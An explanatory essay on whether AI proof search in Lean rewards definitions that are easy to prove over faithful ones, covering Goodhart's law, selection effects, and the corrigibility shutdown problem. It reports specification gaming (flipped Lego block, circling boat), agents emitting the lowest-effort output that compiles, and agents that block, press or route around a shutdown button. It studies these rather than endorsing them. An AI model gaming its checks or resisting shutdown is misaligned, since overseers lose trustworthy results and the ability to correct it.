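# Does AI proof search favour definitions that are easy to prove things about over definitions that are faithful?

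## What does a proof checker certify, and what does it leave to the definitions?

Automated theorem proving uses computer programs to find and check mathematical proofs. For decades, people found most proofs, then spent years rewriting them in a language that a computer could verify. By late 2026, AI systems could do both jobs for research-level mathematics. Researchers who study advanced AI systems can use the same tools, but they ask their questions in ordinary words, such as whether a system would seek power or accept correction. A person or program has to translate those questions into mathematics before a search for proofs can begin. The dispute is over whether the search then favours translations that make theorems easy to prove over translations that preserve what people meant.

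A *target concept* is the informal idea that somebody wants to reason about, and a *formal definition* replaces it with an exact condition on mathematical objects. A *theorem* is a statement that follows by logic from definitions and axioms, and a *proof* is the chain of steps that establishes it. For example, corrigibility is roughly the property of an AI system that lets its operators correct it or shut it down. A crude formal definition might count a system as corrigible if it halts whenever it receives a shutdown command. It follows that a system that cuts the cable carrying its shutdown commands is corrigible, because it never receives a command that it fails to obey. The proof takes one line and contains no mistake, but nobody who cares about corrigibility would accept the conclusion, because the definition doesn't capture the target concept.

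*Fidelity* is how well a formal definition matches its target concept. *Provability* is whether a given prover, with a given budget, can prove the desired theorem using that definition. A definition can have one without the other, as the cable example shows. Most concepts worth arguing about have several *definitional variants*, which are rival formal definitions of the same concept, and their provability may differ greatly.

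A *proof checker* is a program that verifies that each step of a formal proof follows logically. *Formalization* is the translation of an informal definition, statement or proof into a formal language, and someone must do this before the checker can run. *Proof search* means automatically generating and checking candidate proofs. It also includes any choices about how to state the problem that the person who set the task left open.

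### Lean and Mathlib

Lean is the proof checker most popular among mathematicians. Leonardo de Moura introduced it in 2013 while at Microsoft (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). A user, human or AI, can build a proof with automation of any complexity, but the automation must produce a low-level object called a proof term. A small core program called the kernel checks that term and does nothing else. According to the Lean reference manual, bugs in the automation therefore do not threaten the soundness of the system. The kernel can also have bugs, and its developers fixed one that affected soundness in July 2026 (Lean, 2026, release notes).

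The Lean manual distinguishes between whether a theorem has a valid proof and what the theorem's statement means. Lean can check the proof, but for the meaning of the statement, people must either trust the definitions or read them.

The strictest check in the manual uses a tool called comparator. One person writes a challenge file, which contains the theorem's statement and a blank where the proof should go, and a second party, possibly a hostile one, submits a solution. Comparator then confirms that the solution's statement is identical to the challenge's, including every definition it depends on, that the kernels in use accept the proof, and that the proof relies only on axioms from an agreed list. The manual classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberately misleading ones, and recommends comparator whenever a proof might be either. It lists human error in the challenge file as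 a remaining risk. Comparator matches one formal statement against another, so it can't check whether the challenge correctly expresses the informal idea. A challenge may also leave a definition blank for the solver to fill in, which gives the solver some control over what the theorem is about.

Most Lean projects build on Mathlib, a shared library that Mario Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl started in 2017, instead of defining everything themselves. According to Hales, by October 2026 it held nearly 300,000 theorems, more than 100,000 definitions and 2.5 million lines of code from over 700 contributors. A human maintainer must approve every addition, and there were around 30 maintainers when *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) described the process.

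Baanen and colleagues argue that code needs human review even though Lean checks the proofs, because a piece of mathematics usually allows several designs that differ greatly in usability, and choosing among them takes expert knowledge. Their argument is more about convenience for later users than about fidelity, but their paper also gives an example of a convenient convention that changes what a statement means. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at 0, so 3 − 5 equals 0. This guarantees that subtracting one natural number from another always gives a natural number, but someone who doesn't know the rule can write a formula that looks right and means something else. The mistake is common enough that Mathlib's developers have a prototype tool that warns about it.

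The maintainers have checked that Mathlib's versions of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis are correct translations, according to the Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a page of advice for people who believe they have proved something important. This matters, the page explains, because anyone can write down a complicated statement, name it TheRiemannHypothesis and prove it. Lean's syntax even allows a user to redefine the natural numbers and then prove a sentence that only looks like Fermat's Last Theorem.

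### A Fermat's Last Theorem that compiles and is false

Deceit is not necessary for this kind of failure. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives a two-line example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Buzzard's code defines a statement under the name FermatsLastTheorem:

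for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

In Lean the natural numbers include 0. A version of Fermat's Last Theorem stated for all natural numbers a, b and c is trivially false, because aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when a = b = c = 0 and n = 3.

Lean nevertheless compiles the definition without error, because at that stage it checks only that the expression is a well-formed mathematical statement built from things already in the library. The name plays no part in the check. Anyone who tries to prove the statement will fail, because it is false and, bugs aside, no proof of a false statement will compile. They could instead prove its negation, using the three zeros as the counterexample. Someone who looked only at names and check marks would then conclude that a computer had refuted Fermat's Last Theorem. Any mathematician competent in Lean could also find the fault in a moment by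 reading the two lines.

The repaired statement must require each of the three numbers to be nonzero. If the author excludes only the case where all three are 0, the equation 0ⁿ + 1ⁿ = 1ⁿ is still a counterexample.

Buzzard's error is benign in that it makes the statement false, so an attempt at a proof exposes it. An error in the other direction makes the statement too weak, and then the proof succeeds, probably sooner than it should. A legitimate statement in Mathlib shows how this can happen. Alongside the usual form of Fermat's Last Theorem, Mathlib has a relaxed variant for number systems in general, which allows solutions made of units (elements that have a multiplicative inverse) and common multiples of such solutions. Over the natural numbers, the variant is equivalent to the original. Over the real numbers, or any other field, every nonzero element is a unit, so the exception covers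 every solution and the variant holds trivially. The original is false over the real numbers, since 1³ + 1³ = c³ when c is the cube root of 2. Lean would certify the variant in both settings, although it is a deep theorem over the natural numbers and trivial over the reals.

A *vacuous result* is a correct theorem with no interesting content, often because nothing satisfies its assumptions. Proof checkers do not reject such theorems. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), the mathematician Alex Kontorovich points out that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, and that mathematicians still have to decide what is interesting.

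The obvious remedy is to read the statement, which is easy for Fermat's Last Theorem but quickly becomes laborious for other results. In the same post on Xena, Buzzard describes a Lean formalization of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, whose statement alone depends on more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib. He also discusses a computer-checked proof, announced by the company Axiom in 2026, of the classification of finite simple groups, the catalogue of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The definitions behind that statement take up about 5,600 lines in an AI-generated library, and Buzzard had not met anybody who claimed to have carefully checked the ones for the sporadic groups.

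He adds that the best evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's system managed to prove it. That seems fair for the classification, because mathematicians already had good reason to believe the theorem, and an error in the definition of one group would most likely have made the formal statement false. A proof is much weaker evidence against errors that make a statement easier to prove. It also provides little evidence of correctness when nobody knows beforehand which theorems should hold, as is usual with a new concept.

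### Carnap's criteria

Corrigibility and power have no settled meaning to compare the code with, as Fermat's Last Theorem does, so a definition of either has to make the concept more precise. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called replacing a concept with a more precise one *explication*, and treated it most fully in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). He proposed four *desiderata* for it, which are properties that any acceptable definition should have, stated before anyone chooses the definition.

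The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* describes Carnap's criteria for replacing a vague concept with a new one. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to preserve many of its intended uses. It should be exact, with a place in a sufficiently clear language, and fruitful, which means that it helps people formulate laws or connects with theories that already work. Simplicity matters only for choosing between candidates that meet the other criteria. Carnap did not require a perfect match with the old concept. For example, people once counted whales as fish, and biologists got a more useful concept by departing from that usage. He thought that no single replacement for a vague concept is the correct one, and that replacements are better or worse for a given purpose.

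A definition written in Lean is almost automatically exact. Proving a theorem about it gives some evidence of its fruitfulness, because theorems that link a concept to others help make it useful. The proof gives no direct evidence of the definition's similarity to the informal concept, because it starts from the formal definition and never refers to the informal one.

One of Carnap's own cases shows the difference. Scientists often remark that some evidence E confirms a hypothesis H. Carnap separated two exact versions of this, using the probability P(H | E) of the hypothesis given the evidence:

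- E confirms H absolutely if P(H | E) is above some fixed threshold.
- E confirms H incrementally if P(H | E) is greater than P(H), so that the evidence raises the probability.

Suppose someone wants to prove that if E confirms H, and H logically implies H′, then E confirms H′. With the absolute version the proof is immediate, because H′ is at least as probable as H given any evidence. With the incremental version the theorem fails, because H′ could be a logical truth, whose probability is already 1 and can't be raised by any evidence. A researcher who wanted the theorem could adopt the absolute version, and a proof checker would accept the proof. That would not establish that scientists mean the absolute version when they talk about confirmation, and they seem to mean sometimes one and sometimes the other. In 1945 the philosopher Carl Hempel showed that several plausible assumptions about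 confirmation together imply that every hypothesis confirms every other. Carnap attributed this absurd result to mixing the two versions, since some of the assumptions suit the absolute version and others the incremental one.

### Agent foundations and the price of a proof

Agent foundations is research that seeks mathematical definitions and theorems about goals, agency and correction in AI systems. *My research agenda in agent foundations* describes these formal foundations as lacking so far, and compares the hope for them to what Newton's *Principia* did for motion. In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair, who works in the field, explains that it studies a real phenomenon, agents, by almost entirely mathematical methods, and that researchers are still working out which mathematical objects are the right ones. A pure mathematician can study any consistent structure, but a theorem about corrigible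 agents is useful for safety only if the systems that engineers build at least approximately satisfy its definitions, and if "corrigible" in the theorem means something close to what their operators need. A long reply to the post argues that infinitely many elegant sets of rules fail to describe the world, and that without experiments nobody can tell whether a given theory of agency is one of them. Altair's model for the field is the theory of computation, which Alan Turing worked out largely by thought, but the reply's author suspects that computation was unusually easy to formalize. If so, agent foundations depends more on its definitions than most mathematics does, and has fewer outside checks on them.

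Formal proofs now take much less human labour. Hales estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of spheres, took about 20 work-years. On 4 September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its system Claude had produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, working largely on its own for 11 days and writing 13 million lines of Lean. Readers can learn what the proof establishes without reading those lines, because comparator confirmed that its statement matches the one in Mathlib.

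OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 mathematics problems and on 6 October 2026 released 722 of its manuscripts, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Buzzard reports on Xena that around 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, though in some cases the code leaves out the paper's main theorem. OpenAI later retracted three papers over a sign error, the kind of fault that a proof checker catches. None of the three had Lean code. A proof checker does not catch a poorly chosen definition, however. The related-work survey in *Lean Pool* (2026), which describes an AI-maintained archive of formal mathematics, notes that experts who assess AI-generated mathematics ask for appropriate definitions and faithful statements as well as complete proofs.

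Easier proof search may make unfaithful definitions more common. If developers reward an AI system whenever the checker accepts a proof, and the system can also influence the definitions, then definitions that make the theorem easy to prove will produce more accepted proofs than definitions that match the target concept. Researchers may end up with many correct theorems labelled "corrigibility" that describe a different property. This would be a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become a worse guide once people select on it.

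Faster proof search might instead help researchers test their definitions. A researcher who needs a year for each proof has to settle on one definition early and defend it. If a proof takes hours, the researcher can try the same theorem under twenty variants of the definition, see which ones it holds under, and learn how much of the conclusion depends on the choice.

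## Why would a search for proofs favour convenient definitions?

Suppose a researcher hopes to show that a corrigible AI agent builds only corrigible successors. The researcher asks an AI system to write a definition of corrigibility in Lean and prove the theorem from it. The argument that the system will end up with an unfaithful definition has four steps:

1. Several definitional variants are available, because the researcher left the choice open.
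2. The system attempts the proof under some or all of them.
3. The system, or the person running it, keeps the attempts that the proof checker accepts and discards the others.
4. Nobody scores fidelity at any stage.

If the theorem is easier to prove under the unfaithful variants, they will make up a larger share of the results than of the candidates, even if the system has no preference for them and can't identify them.

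Some unfaithful variants make this theorem very easy to prove. It is vacuously true if the definition is so strict that no agent satisfies it, and it is also true if the definition is so loose that every agent does, since every successor is then corrigible. Either proof takes a line or two. A definition that people would recognise as corrigibility has to lie between these extremes, where the proof might take months or the theorem might be false.

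The general phenomenon is called specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) collects around 60 examples of AI systems that met the letter of an objective but missed the intended outcome. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, but the arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. In another, a boat in a racing game earned reward for hitting green blocks along the course, so it circled, hitting the same blocks, and never finished the race.

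The height measurement in the Lego task was accurate, and a proof checker's verdict almost always is too. The problem in both cases is what the reward leaves out. Krakovna and colleagues add that correct specification can matter more as training algorithms improve, because a very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a worse one would miss. This may not carry over to proofs, since a better prover can also find the harder proof that a faithful definition requires.

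### Searching, training and publishing

A search can come to favour convenient definitions within a single run. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) describes a tree search, a method that extends promising partial attempts and neglects the rest. The reward depends on whether the Lean compiler accepts an attempt. When the theorem is fixed, every branch is an attempt to prove the same statement. If branches could also use different definitions, those with easy definitions would earn rewards sooner, and the search would devote more computation to them.

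In reinforcement learning, the effect lasts beyond the run. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) describes a prover that learns from whether Lean accepts the whole proof and each tactic (a command that carries out part of a proof). The training method subtracts the average reward over attempts at the same problem, so an attempt counts as good only if it scores above that average. If those attempts used different definitions, the ones with easy definitions would beat the average more often, and training would make the model more likely to choose such definitions on later problems.

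*Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) also tested a reward based on the number of tactics in a proof, on the reasoning that fewer steps often mean a more elegant proof, but found no obvious improvement. If a prover could choose its definitions, such a reward would favour the easiest one even if the prover could complete the proof with any of them.

Neither effect can arise when someone else fixes the statement and its definitions, as benchmark makers do. Even then, the scoring may not measure fidelity. Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu argue in *ProofGate* that the pass rates reported for Lean provers mix up whether the proof is sound, whether the formal statement matches the problem, and whether the problem is vacuous. How AI systems behave when they can choose the definitions is an empirical question, though The Omega Institute's *Default Failure Modes* gives a rule from one Lean project that agents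 under pressure for throughput produce the lowest-effort output that compiles.

People select too, when they decide what to publish. A researcher may try to prove a theorem under six definitions, succeed under one, and write a paper about that one, without intending to mislead. Statisticians have long worried about similar selection in data analysis, and AI agents have made it easier. According to *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), a user can now have agents run many analyses, none with a major error, until one supports the desired conclusion, although agents also make such selection easier to detect. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) likewise describes AI analysts using defensible methods to reach different conclusions from the same data.

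*Inference after coding agents* (2026) found that whether agents picked the favourable analysis depended on the model and the context. In one application, two AI reviewers judged up to 99.5% of the agents' analyses methodologically sound. Checking each analysis for errors therefore tells a reader little about whether somebody selected it, and the same is true of checking a proof.

Agreement between independent groups may not help either. *The Random Analyst* (Biau, 2026) considers studies that each compute many unbiased estimates of the same quantity and report the largest. In one example, the true value is 0, each estimate averages 100 observations, and each study chooses among 2,981 estimates. The reported value averages about 0.354. It also varies less from study to study than an estimate chosen in advance, with a standard deviation of 0.033 instead of 0.100. The studies agree closely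 on a wrong answer, even though two of them have only a 1 in 2,981 chance of choosing the same estimate.

Similarly, three groups might each prove that corrigibility passes to successors, using different definitions. If each group had kept whichever definition gave the theorem, their agreement would make the result look robust but provide little evidence about corrigibility. Biau shows that evaluating the selected analysis on fresh data removes the error, because the lucky fluctuation doesn't recur. Rerunning a proof doesn't help, because an unfaithful definition yields the same theorem every time. The equivalent of fresh data would be a test of the definition's fidelity that wasn't used to choose it.

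These selection effects also differ in how long they last. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares selection among a model's outputs with changes to its weights and to reused prompts. In one production system, a revised prompt raised a judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, but precision at finding defects stayed the same. A faulty definition in a shared library resembles a reused prompt because people can read and correct it, but until they do, every later proof that builds on it has the same fault.

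### A count of 100 definitions

To illustrate how large the effect could be, suppose there are 100 candidate definitions, 10 of them faithful, and a system attempts the theorem once under each.

A weak prover proves the theorem under 5% of the 10 faithful definitions and 40% of the 90 unfaithful ones, which is an average of 0.5 faithful and 36 unfaithful definitions. About 1.4% of the definitions under which it succeeds are therefore faithful, compared with 10% of the candidates.

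A strong prover succeeds on 90% of the faithful definitions and 95% of the unfaithful ones. It proves the theorem under 9 faithful and 85.5 unfaithful definitions, which brings the faithful share back to about 9.5%. Most of the bias towards unfaithful definitions is gone, because this prover succeeds on the hard cases nearly as often as the easy ones. The faithful share is still low because 90% of the candidates were unfaithful to begin with, which a stronger prover doesn't change.

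If the theorem is false under every faithful definition, it has no proof under any of them. Even the strongest prover could then prove it only under unfaithful definitions.

The weak prover loses the faithful definitions because the proofs, though they exist, are too hard for it to find. This is *selection by difficulty*. In the last case the cause is *selection by truth*, because the theorem holds under some definitions and not under others. Better provers reduce selection by difficulty but not selection by truth, which would affect even a perfect prover that found every existing proof. If the theorem holds under 3 of the 10 faithful definitions and 80 of the 90 others, a perfect prover ends up with 83 definitions, of which 3 (3.6%) are faithful.

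Selection by truth can also favour faithful definitions. If the theorem holds under 9 of the faithful definitions and only 30 of the others, faithful definitions make up 9 of the 39 under which the perfect prover succeeds, or 23%, more than double their starting share. If a theorem is false under every faithful definition, the researcher was wrong about corrigibility, which is useful to know. A strong prover might prove the negation, but the researcher will miss the error if they keep only proofs of the original theorem and never look at the failures.

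Training is one of two things that could undo the benefit of a stronger prover. Suppose that in each round the model proposes faithful and unfaithful definitions in the same proportions as among the previous round's successes. Each round then multiplies the odds of a faithful proposal by the ratio of the faithful success rate to the unfaithful one. If 10% of proposals are faithful at first, the weak prover's ratio of 1/8 reduces that to about one in 580 after two rounds. The strong prover's ratio of 18/19 barely changes the share in one round, but reduces it to about 0.7% after fifty. Real training doesn't follow this rule exactly, and success rates change during training, but small differences can accumulate.

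A more capable system can probably think of more definitions as well as prove more theorems, so the pool of candidates also grows. If it proposes 1,000 definitions and the number of faithful ones stays at 10, the faithful share is just under 1% at the strong prover's success rates. The warning from Krakovna and colleagues does apply here, since the extra capability goes into finding more ways to satisfy the specification.

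### The sign of the correlation

Fidelity is a matter of degree, and so is the difficulty of a proof. In a continuous version of the model, each candidate definition has a fidelity and a provability, both of which follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). Their correlation is r. A candidate with provability p has an expected fidelity of r × p. The system draws N candidates independently and picks the one with the highest provability, so

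expected fidelity of the pick = r × (expected maximum of N standard normal draws).

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) derives the same relation for language models, where a program generates N answers and an imperfect reward model picks the best. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives the expected maximum as about 1.54 for 10 draws and 2.51 for 100. An approximation in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives 3.24 for 1,000 draws.

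| Candidates (N) | Expected provability of the pick | Expected fidelity if r = 0.3 | Expected fidelity if r = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 | −0.46 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | −0.97 |

The units are standard deviations, and 0 is the fidelity of an average candidate. With r = 0.3, searching through 1,000 definitions yields one whose expected fidelity is at about the 83rd percentile of the candidates, though it would still be worse than average about one time in six. With r = −0.3, the expected fidelity is at about the 17th percentile. Picking a definition at random would be better in that case, and trying more candidates would make the expected result worse.

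The dispute depends largely on the sign of r. Someone who thinks good concepts tend to yield theorems will expect r to be positive. But it could also be negative, because real agents have limited computing power, mistaken beliefs and operators who disagree with one another, and a definition that allows for all this is probably more faithful and harder to prove things about. In the count of 100 definitions, the correlation between being faithful and being proved is closer to zero for the strong prover (about −0.07) than for the weak one (about −0.22). For a prover that finds every proof, only selection by truth could make the correlation positive.

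Much of the mathematical work on Goodhart's law doesn't address this question, because it assumes that the measure already tracks the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat the measure as the goal plus an error. For most of their results, they assume the error is independent of the goal, which makes the correlation between measure and goal positive. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, let the error depend on the goal. They find that when both are normally distributed, raising the measure still raises the goal, and they call this case benign. But they also assume that the goal varies more than the error, which is enough to make the correlation between measure and goal positive. If that correlation were negative, raising the measure would lower the goal under their formula.

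People design exam scores and reward models to track a goal, so it is natural to assume that they do. Provability became the criterion in proof search because a computer can check it, and nobody designed it to track whether a definition is faithful.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways selecting on a measure can fail. All four could affect a search for definitions, and the model with a single correlation covers only the mildest.

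*Regressional* Goodhart occurs when the measure is the goal plus noise, so that selecting for a high measure also selects for noise. The r = 0.3 column of the table shows this case. The best of 100 candidates is 2.51 standard deviations above average in provability but only 0.75 in fidelity, so the researcher gains some fidelity, but less than the provability score would suggest. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in agent foundations, describes this as seemingly the easiest kind to beat, since one can discount the measure using Bayesian reasoning. It contrasts this with the extremal kind, which is harder to anticipate.

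*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection reaches a region where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. Among definitions that competent researchers would write, easier proofs might well go with clearer concepts, but the definitions that are easiest to prove things about include those that nothing satisfies. A search that goes far enough will find them unless the task also requires a proof that something satisfies the definition.

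In *causal* Goodhart, someone intervenes on the measure, but the goal doesn't improve with it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length, which may go with quality because informative answers tend to be both long and good, but making an answer longer doesn't make it better. With definitions, a prover might add an extra assumption when a proof gets stuck. The proof then succeeds, but the definition is no more faithful than before.

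*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another agent with different goals. Manheim and Garrabrant include cases where the person in charge creates the problem by offering an incentive. They call these cobra effects, after a story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. Rewarding a prover for accepted proofs fits the description of a cobra effect if the prover can change the definitions.

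### Where the simple model fails

The formula above assumes normal distributions, but recent theory shows that the effect of selection depends heavily on how common extreme errors are. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens when an imperfect score is used to pick the best of N candidates. If true quality is bounded and the error is independent of it, the quality of the chosen candidate keeps improving as N grows when errors are normal, but can fall back to the average of an unselected candidate when errors have heavier tails, meaning that extreme values are more common. For heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest as a rough guide that when the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, selecting more narrowly than the top 49% may be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

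*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) recommends a bounded or light-tailed reward to prevent failures caused by heavy tails, but that wouldn't be enough for proof search. A checker's yes-or-no verdict is already bounded, and the weak prover in the count still favoured convenient definitions under that reward.

Uneven variation in errors probably matters more for definitions than heavy tails do. Gui and colleagues prove that if errors vary most among low-quality candidates, selection can do worse than random choice even when the errors are normally distributed. Unfaithful definitions are varied, so their provability very likely ranges widely, from hopeless to trivial. Suppose 10% of candidates are faithful, with provability averaging 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, while the rest average 0 with a standard deviation of 2. Fidelity and provability are then positively correlated. Keeping every definition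 with provability above 0 raises the faithful share from 10% to about 13%, but keeping only those above 4 lowers it to about 0.1%.

Such reversals may not be common in practice. Gui and colleagues found few of them in public collections of AI-generated answers, all in code generation. In their simulations, however, a score could rank candidates quite well overall and still be unreliable among the highest-scoring ones. So even a good average correlation between provability and fidelity would not show that the most provable definition is faithful.

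The model also assumes that the N candidates are independent. An AI system asked for 1,000 definitions may produce many small variations on a few ideas, which gives the search far fewer than 1,000 distinct options. Biau proves a version of this for statistical analyses, in which the amount of distortion depends on how different the candidates are. Near-copies would make both columns of the table less extreme.

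Finally, r may change when the source of the definitions changes. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a measure's quality by its correlation with the goal under ordinary behaviour, but that correlation can break down when behaviour changes. In its traffic simulation, an AI system that controlled cars earned a high score by stopping indefinitely on a motorway on-ramp. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so the flaw in the score did not show up in ordinary driving. The paper's guarantee of real improvement weakens as the new behaviour departs from the old. Researchers could estimate r from the definitions in published papers, but people chose those definitions, often because they seemed sensible, so the estimate might not hold for the thousands of variants that an AI system could generate.

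## What do convenient definitions look like in the formal theory of AI agents?

At least five kinds of choice can make a theorem about agents easier to prove without making it more informative. The examples below are about corrigibility, and each theorem has a correct proof that is one or two lines long.

The assumptions may describe nothing that exists:

- Assumption: a computer program V decides correctly, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever behave incorrigibly.
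- Theorem: an operator who deploys only agents that V approves will never deploy an incorrigible one.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proves that V can't exist, because it would solve the halting problem, the task of deciding for every program whether it eventually stops. The theorem that assumes V is still correct, but no operator could apply it.

A definition may already contain the conclusion:

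- Definition: a successor is an agent that another agent creates and that has the same values as its creator.
- Theorem: if corrigibility depends only on an agent's values, every successor of a corrigible agent is corrigible.

A corrigible agent could still build an incorrigible machine, which simply wouldn't count as a successor.

The domain may leave out the hard cases:

- Domain: agents whose only possible actions are to work and to stop.
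- Theorem: no agent disables its off switch.

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, finds a limitation of this kind in Orseau and Armstrong's 2016 proposal for agents that people can safely interrupt. Their method needs a set of possible states that includes neither the agent nor the shutdown signals, so the agent can't plan to tamper with those signals.

A weaker quantifier may replace a stronger one:

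- Strong: every action that maximizes the agent's utility leaves the off switch working.
- Weak: some action that maximizes the agent's utility leaves the off switch working.

When the agent is indifferent, the weak statement is true and the strong one is false. For example, if disabling the switch and leaving it alone are both worth 10, the agent might do either. Hudson acknowledges a related gap in the paper's method, which doesn't strictly discourage an agent from blocking updates when it loses nothing by doing so.

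Finally, a term may have an easier technical sense than its ordinary one:

- Definition: an agent is truthful if every sentence it utters is true.
- Theorem: an agent that never speaks is truthful.

People usually expect a truthful adviser not to mislead them by leaving things out, and the definition doesn't require that.

Some of these choices are normal modelling practice. Every model leaves something out, so a narrow domain is a fault only if the target concept was meant to cover the missing cases.

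### The shutdown problem

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, introduced the term to the study of AI. Their informal concept is broad. A corrigible agent tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to correct it, doesn't deceive them, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves their ability to shut it down. To make progress, they studied a small part of this, an agent with a shutdown button. They wrote that they were not yet sure what corrigible behaviour entails, but that the agent's utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, should meet at least five desiderata:

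1. It gives the agent an incentive to shut down if somebody presses the button.
2. It gives the agent no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It gives the agent no incentive to press the button itself or cause somebody else to.
4. It gives the agent an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximizes its normal utility function.

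In the model, the agent takes a first action a₁, observes whether somebody has pressed the button, and then takes a second action. N is the normal utility function, and S is a utility function that rewards shutting down. The simplest proposal is to use N if nobody presses the button and S if somebody does.

This fails for almost any choice of numbers. Suppose normal operation is worth 10, shutdown is worth 2, and the programmers press the button half the time. An agent that leaves the button alone expects 6. If it can block the button and loses 1 by doing so, it expects 9, so it blocks the button. If shutdown is worth 20 instead, the agent expects 15 from leaving the button alone and 20 from pressing it, so it presses the button itself.

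*Utility indifference*, a technique due to Armstrong, adds a correction f to make the two cases equally valuable:

U = N, if nobody presses the button

U = S + f(a₁), if somebody presses it

f(a₁) = E[N | not pressed; a₁] − E[S | pressed; a₁]

Here E[N | not pressed; a₁] is the expected value of N after the first action, given that nobody presses the button. In the example where shutdown is worth 2, f is 10 − 2 = 8, so a press is now also worth 10. Blocking the button still yields 9, so the agent doesn't block it.

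In general, the expected value of S cancels out in the pressed case and leaves the expected value of N in the unpressed case. Both cases therefore have the same expected value, and

E[U; a₁] = E[N | not pressed; a₁].

The probability of a press no longer appears, so the agent won't give up any of the quantity on the right-hand side in order to change that probability.

The construction meets the first desideratum. Since f depends only on the first action, it can't affect the choice of the second, so an agent that sees the button pressed maximizes S by shutting down. The construction also meets the fifth desideratum on one reading, because before the agent observes whether the button is pressed, it acts exactly like an N-maximizer that believes nobody will press it. Soares and colleagues add that the construction meets even this desideratum in an undesirable way.

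The fourth fails entirely. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy construction machinery. Making the machines stop on command would reduce N by 0.01 units, and leaving that feature out would reduce S by a million units if somebody pressed the button. The agent leaves it out, because the lower expected value of S raises f by a million, which cancels the loss and leaves the agent 0.01 units better off.

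The second and third desiderata fail too. Suppose N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that just watches the coin expects 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button on tails. Then the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so E[N | not pressed] is 10, and the agent builds the arm. This violates the third desideratum. If somebody else had installed an arm that pressed the button on heads, the agent would have an incentive to remove it, which violates the second. Soares and colleagues call this managing the news. The agent acts as if committing to press the button after bad luck prevented the bad luck.

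They thought that a different way of reasoning about counterfactuals might fix the coin problem. The construction machinery seemed harder to fix, because compensating the agent is central to the technique. They also saw a tension between the fourth and fifth desiderata, since an agent that maximizes N until somebody presses the button has no reason to use resources to keep its successors obedient.

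### How to prove that this agent is corrigible

All the theorems behind this analysis are correct, and a selective author could assemble the favourable ones into a success. Define an agent as corrigible if

- after it sees that somebody has pressed the button, it chooses the action that S ranks highest;
- before that, it never accepts a lower value of E[N | not pressed] in order to change the probability of a press;
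- if nobody presses the button, its second action maximizes N.

The theorem is that every agent that maximizes U is corrigible. The first and third conditions follow from the definition of U, and the second follows from the equation for E[U; a₁]. A proof checker would accept the argument, yet the theorem applies to the agent that builds the arm and the agent whose machinery ignores shutdown commands. The second condition permits building the arm because it measures sacrifice by a quantity that the arm increases, even though it reads like a ban on making sacrifices to manipulate the button.

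Another author could keep all five desiderata and shrink the model, so that the agent observes only whether somebody has pressed the button and has no action that creates other machines. The agent then has no news to manage, because there is no coin, and the fourth desideratum holds vacuously, because there are no successors. In this model, the utility-indifferent agent satisfies all five desiderata as long as a press is neither certain nor impossible. Soares and colleagues started with a model about this small and found the failures after they enlarged it.

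They reported those failures plainly. Their abstract describes the problem as wide open, and one section sets out the concerns with utility indifference, including a formal theorem about the neglected successors. The paper is therefore not an example of researchers adopting a convenient definition, though an author would have to remove little to make it one. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still describes making an agent stably indifferent to correction as an unsolved design problem.

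### Later definitions of corrigibility

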